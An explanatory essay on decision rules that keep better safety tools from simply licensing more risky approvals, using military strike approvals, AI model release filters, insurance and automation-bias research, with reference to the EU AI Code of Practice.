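Under this rule, the approver reads the proposal without the harm estimate and writes down how much harm its benefit would justify. Suppose a commander decides that destroying a small weapons store would justify at most two civilian deaths. If the estimate is four, the commander refuses, even though the general limit is five. A commander who saw the estimate first could easily have approved the strike just because four is below the limit. A good tool can still lead to more approvals under this rule, because the commander can say yes if planners reduce the expected deaths to one.

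The main drawback is wasted time. If 60 of 100 proposals are over the threshold, the approver weighs the benefits of 60 proposals that will be rejected anyway. Someone else could reject those 60 first, but the approver would then know that all the remaining proposals were under the threshold.

The rule fails if an approver who wants the strike writes down a high figure. Keeping a record of the figures makes this easier to notice. If commanders would accept two deaths to destroy a weapons store before the tool arrived and six to destroy a similar one a year later, their standard has probably changed.

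### Fixing the threshold in advance

Setting a risk threshold before a safeguard exists makes it harder to change the threshold to suit the safeguard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees this as a strength of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with part of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code define measurable levels of risk in advance, so they can't easily adjust their tolerance just before a release. But they choose the levels themselves, and can revise them later if they record how and why.

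A fixed threshold doesn't keep total harm from rising. In the earlier example of an office with 400 possible decisions, total harm doubled although the threshold stayed at 10. To prevent this, the office would have to tighten the threshold when it adopts the tool.

| Threshold with the tool | Approved | Total harm | Total benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
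| About 7.1 | 141 | 500 | 1,410 | 910 |
| 5 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 | 750 |

A threshold of about 7.1 keeps total harm at 500, the level before the tool, while allowing 41 more decisions than before. Compared with a threshold of 10, it halves total harm and reduces net benefit by only 9%, because the decisions it excludes do almost as much harm as good. The loss would be larger if the more harmful decisions also brought more benefit.

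A threshold set early may also be wrong, so the office needs a way to change it. One option is to let someone with no stake in the current proposals decide on any change, and to apply the change only to future proposals.

### Using a cautious estimate

Suppose a company tests a filter with 1,000 attacks and the filter blocks 990. The best estimate is that it misses 1%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.8%, and a cautious company would plan for that figure. The Code requires a safety margin of this kind, which has to allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, improvements after the tests, and people who get around the safeguards. Companies also have to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which they can learn by comparing past estimates with outcomes.

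Caution does the most harm when decision-makers have little information. A bail court that used the upper end of each defendant's estimated risk would jail more people simply because it knew little about them.

Approvers may also discount a figure they know is padded. If an analyst and a supervisor each add 50%, an estimate of 4 becomes 9, and an approver who suspects this may treat it as 3. It is better to add the margin once and show the best estimate beside it. A margin will not cover a harm that the estimate leaves out, such as an attack on the wrong building.

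### Limiting total harm

None of the first three rules stops harm from building up over many approvals. Suppose a company releases an AI model to the public, and 0.1% of users make a harmful request each month. The company decides to allow no more than 50 successful harmful requests a month. The number of users it can accept is:

users = 50 ÷ (0.001 × share of harmful requests that the filter misses)

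| Share blocked | Limit on successes per month | Users permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 500,000 |
| 99% | 50 | 5,000,000 |
| 99% | 25 | 2,500,000 |
| 99% | 5 | 500,000 |

If the limit stays at 50, the better filter lets the company serve ten times as many people, but the number of successful harmful requests doesn't fall. With the original 500,000 users, the better filter would have cut that number from 50 to 5. Halving the limit to 25 keeps a little over half of that reduction and still permits five times as many users as before. A company could therefore agree in advance to lower its limit whenever its safeguards improve.

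A limit on total harm covers both extra approvals and riskier ones. It also accounts for scale, which testing the filter alone can't do. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws a similar lesson from engineering, that a highly reliable component doesn't guarantee a safe system.

The calculation depends on figures that may be wrong. If the filter misses 1.8% of harmful requests instead of 1%, a limit of 50 permits about 2.8 million users rather than 5 million. If the share of users who make harmful requests then doubles as the release widens, the limit permits only 1.4 million.

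The company can't count the successes directly either, because its filter missed those requests. With 50 successes among 5 million users, a monthly check of 10,000 random users would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one. The company would have to estimate the total from the requests it blocks and the filter's test results, then look for signs of harm outside the company.

In other settings, unimportant decisions can use up the limit. Suppose a commander may approve strikes expected to kill a total of 50 civilians a month, and strikes on minor targets already account for 48 of those expected deaths. The commander then can't approve an important strike expected to kill four. A sensible commander will foresee this and be choosier from the start, which is much of the purpose of the limit. But a commander with room left at the end of the month may treat the remainder as an allowance.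 Leaders can also abolish a limit when it starts to constrain them, as the Israeli military did with its daily limit in Gaza.

Limits that companies set separately add up too. If ten companies each allow 50 successful requests, together they allow 500. For a rare catastrophe, the limit has to apply to the probability instead of the count. If ten models each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 1%.

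### Widening use in stages

A company that isn't sure of its filter can start with fewer users. The Code's examples of safeguards include giving vetted users access first and expanding access gradually based on monitoring.

Suppose the company thinks its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, but it really blocks 90%. If a release to 50,000 members of the public lets about five harmful requests succeed each month, a release to 5 million would let about 500 succeed. If the company discovers the mistake during the smaller release, it avoids most of the damage.

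People who would have used the model well have to wait for the wider release. A small release may also miss problems that are rare or slow to appear, and the first users may be more careful than later ones. The company should decide beforehand what would make it go back a stage, since customers will object to losing access. It can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, but not to one that people have already downloaded.

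### Pausing after serious harm

Software companies often give a service an "error budget". If the service fails more often than the budget allows, engineers stop releasing new versions until they have understood and fixed the problem.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson (2026) proposes a stop rule for AI-assisted targeting. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. Hudson wrote in July that no US rule required this. A House defence bill would have extended the Pentagon's AI policy to more of the systems used in targeting, but without an automatic pause. After the Minab school strike, a stop rule could have made the military check whether other targets relied on similarly old intelligence before using Maven for more strikes of that kind.

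Decisions may continue while a tool is paused. If commanders go on ordering strikes with older, less accurate methods, civilians are in more danger during the pause. Pausing the strikes as well avoids that danger, but gives up whatever good they would have done.

Some pauses will also come from bad luck. If each approval has a one in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, an office that approves 500 decisions a year has about a 39% chance of at least one pause, even when the tool works as expected. Reviewers have to establish whether anything was wrong.

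The biggest weakness of requiring an organisation to stop when it finds harm is that this gives it a reason not to look. Somebody who loses nothing from a pause should count the harms, and outsiders should be able to submit evidence. For catastrophic risks, stopping only after serious harm is too late, so near misses should count as well. The Code of Practice tells companies to reassess their safety frameworks after near misses that suggest an unacceptable risk. Companies must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

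### Borrowing remedies from insurance

Insurers have long dealt with moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Three of the insurers' methods have close equivalents in an approval office.

- **Deductibles.** The policyholder pays the first part of any loss. An office could make the unit that approved a decision pay some of the compensation from its own budget.
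- **Exclusions.** The insurer refuses a claim if the policyholder broke the terms, for example through gross negligence. An office could stop protecting approvers from blame if they skipped a required check.
- **Monitoring.** The insurer watches how the policyholder behaves. An office could audit a random sample of approvals.

The paper cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average and became 30% safer. These drivers had volunteered, so monitoring may work less well on approvers who resent it.

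Charging the approver can in principle remove the whole incentive problem. In the earlier example of a $1,000 billion catastrophe, the company bore only $100 billion of the loss and accepted up to a 10% risk, although society's limit was 2%. If the company had to bear $500 billion, it would accept no more than a 2% risk. But few companies could pay that much, and according to the paper, commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion.

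For very large disasters, an insurer's inspections may therefore do more good than the threat of having to pay. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, US plant owners set up a jointly owned insurer and an institute to inspect one another's plants. Only members of the institute can buy the insurer's policies, and the inspections affect their premiums. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though government regulators can still revoke a licence. The plants already had liability insurance when the accident happened, so insurance alone had not been enough to prevent it. Trout works for a company that insures AI and has an interest in this argument, though it did not fund the research.

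People who have to pay for harm may try to reduce their liability rather than the harm. Trout cites evidence that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the harm appears decades later, as with asbestos, because the firm responsible may no longer exist.

Approvers can become too cautious if they are held responsible only for the harm their approvals cause, like judges who are blamed for releasing people but not for detaining them needlessly.

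### Whether human sign-off works

Many organisations rely on a simpler safeguard, requiring a person to approve the tool's recommendations. This helps only if the person notices the tool's mistakes. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, makes people less likely to notice them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

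Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its answers. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose ChatGPT advice contained errors in three of six cases scored 14 points lower for diagnostic reasoning than doctors with error-free advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

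Results are more encouraging when experts do tasks close to their real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the task, and the evidence of automation bias was much weaker among experts doing realistic tasks. In the trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the AI's answers contained clinically significant false details. Cardiologists usually spotted these, and they made fewer errors overall with the AI's help.

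Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify targets, then gave them advice and a chance to change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Their training may be the reason, but people who choose a military career may differ in other ways, and a survey has none of the pressure of combat.

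Task design also matters. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors, again with deliberate errors in half the cases. Some saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on ratings from three other AI models, and scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. An approval form is therefore badly designed if accepting takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation.

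### Green's argument against requiring oversight

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people can't do this reliably, so the requirement makes flawed tools seem acceptable without fixing them. It also lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by blaming the person who approved the decision.

If Green is right, human sign-off can lead to more harm. Suppose an agency's current method makes 15 serious mistakes per 1,000 decisions and a new tool makes 50. The agency would reject the tool without human review, but adopts it because it expects reviewers to catch 90% of the mistakes, leaving five. If the reviewers catch only 40%, 30 mistakes remain, twice as many as before.

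In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that the AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems partly to build trust and encourage organisations to use AI. That aim is reasonable if the oversight works.

A common reply is that removing the reviewer could be worse. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* criticises the law's assumptions about human judgement but still describes oversight as necessary. In the example, the reviewers prevent 20 mistakes per 1,000 decisions if the agency would have adopted the tool even without them. The newer experiments also suggest that Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping, although most tested doctors, not government officials.

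Assigning responsibility is harder. Dobbe recounts a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry. Tesla's first statement stressed that drivers had to stay engaged, but US investigators found that the car's design had let the driver rely too much on Autopilot. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* adds that overseers may have harmful incentives as well as too little skill.

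Green proposes a two-step process instead of simply removing the reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process. Any office can copy part of the first step by adding known mistakes to its reviewers' work and counting how many they catch, while making sure no one acts on the added mistakes. If the reviewers catch 40%, the office should use that figure when it decides whether to adopt the tool.

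### Rules in force in late 2026

The EU's Code contains parts of several of these rules, including thresholds set in advance, safety margins and staged access. A company that follows the Code goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it restricts or withdraws the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It also has to describe what conditions would invalidate its reasons for going ahead.

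This procedure still lets a company turn each safety gain into a wider release, because the company can keep adding safeguards until the model passes. The Code sets no cap on total harm across models or companies, and it doesn't require companies to judge the benefit before they estimate the risk. The leading companies' own frameworks have no such cap either, since none gives even a number for the residual risk the company will accept.

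The AI Act's rules on human oversight mostly don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the EU extended the deadlines for high-risk systems in July. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

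Companies that provide high-risk systems will have to help users become aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects the design of the system and the setting where people use it. For example, a warning won't help much if a reviewer has ten seconds for each case.

### The case against strict limits

All these rules block some good decisions. In the office with 400 possible decisions, a threshold of 5 gives the lowest total harm, but its net benefit is 250 units below that of a threshold of 10. If each unit were a life, the stricter threshold would save 250 fewer lives on balance. The people who would die from the extra approvals might still object to the looser threshold, since the lives it saves would be other people's.

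A limit can also lead people to cause harm that the limit doesn't count. For example, a court can jail more people to stay under a limit on crimes by released defendants. In the US military, emergency air strikes don't have to follow the full estimation procedure, so planners who expect a refusal have a reason to call a strike an emergency.

Limits on one company may send people to another with a weaker filter. Suppose the company with the 99% filter halves its limit and turns away 2.5 million users. This prevents 25 successful harmful requests a month. But if one in ten of those users moves to a rival whose filter blocks only 90%, their 25 successful requests cancel the gain. If all of them move, they make 250. A limit that covers every company avoids this problem, but someone has to divide it between competitors and enforce it.

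An office can make a limit on total harm more flexible by letting approvers borrow from the next period. The commander with room for only two more expected deaths could then approve the important strike expected to kill four, and next month's limit would fall from 50 to 48. Requiring commanders to ask a superior for an exception may restrain them less, since superiors in the Iraq war reportedly granted every such request. Borrowing would also fail to restrain commanders if the office kept waiving the reductions to later limits.
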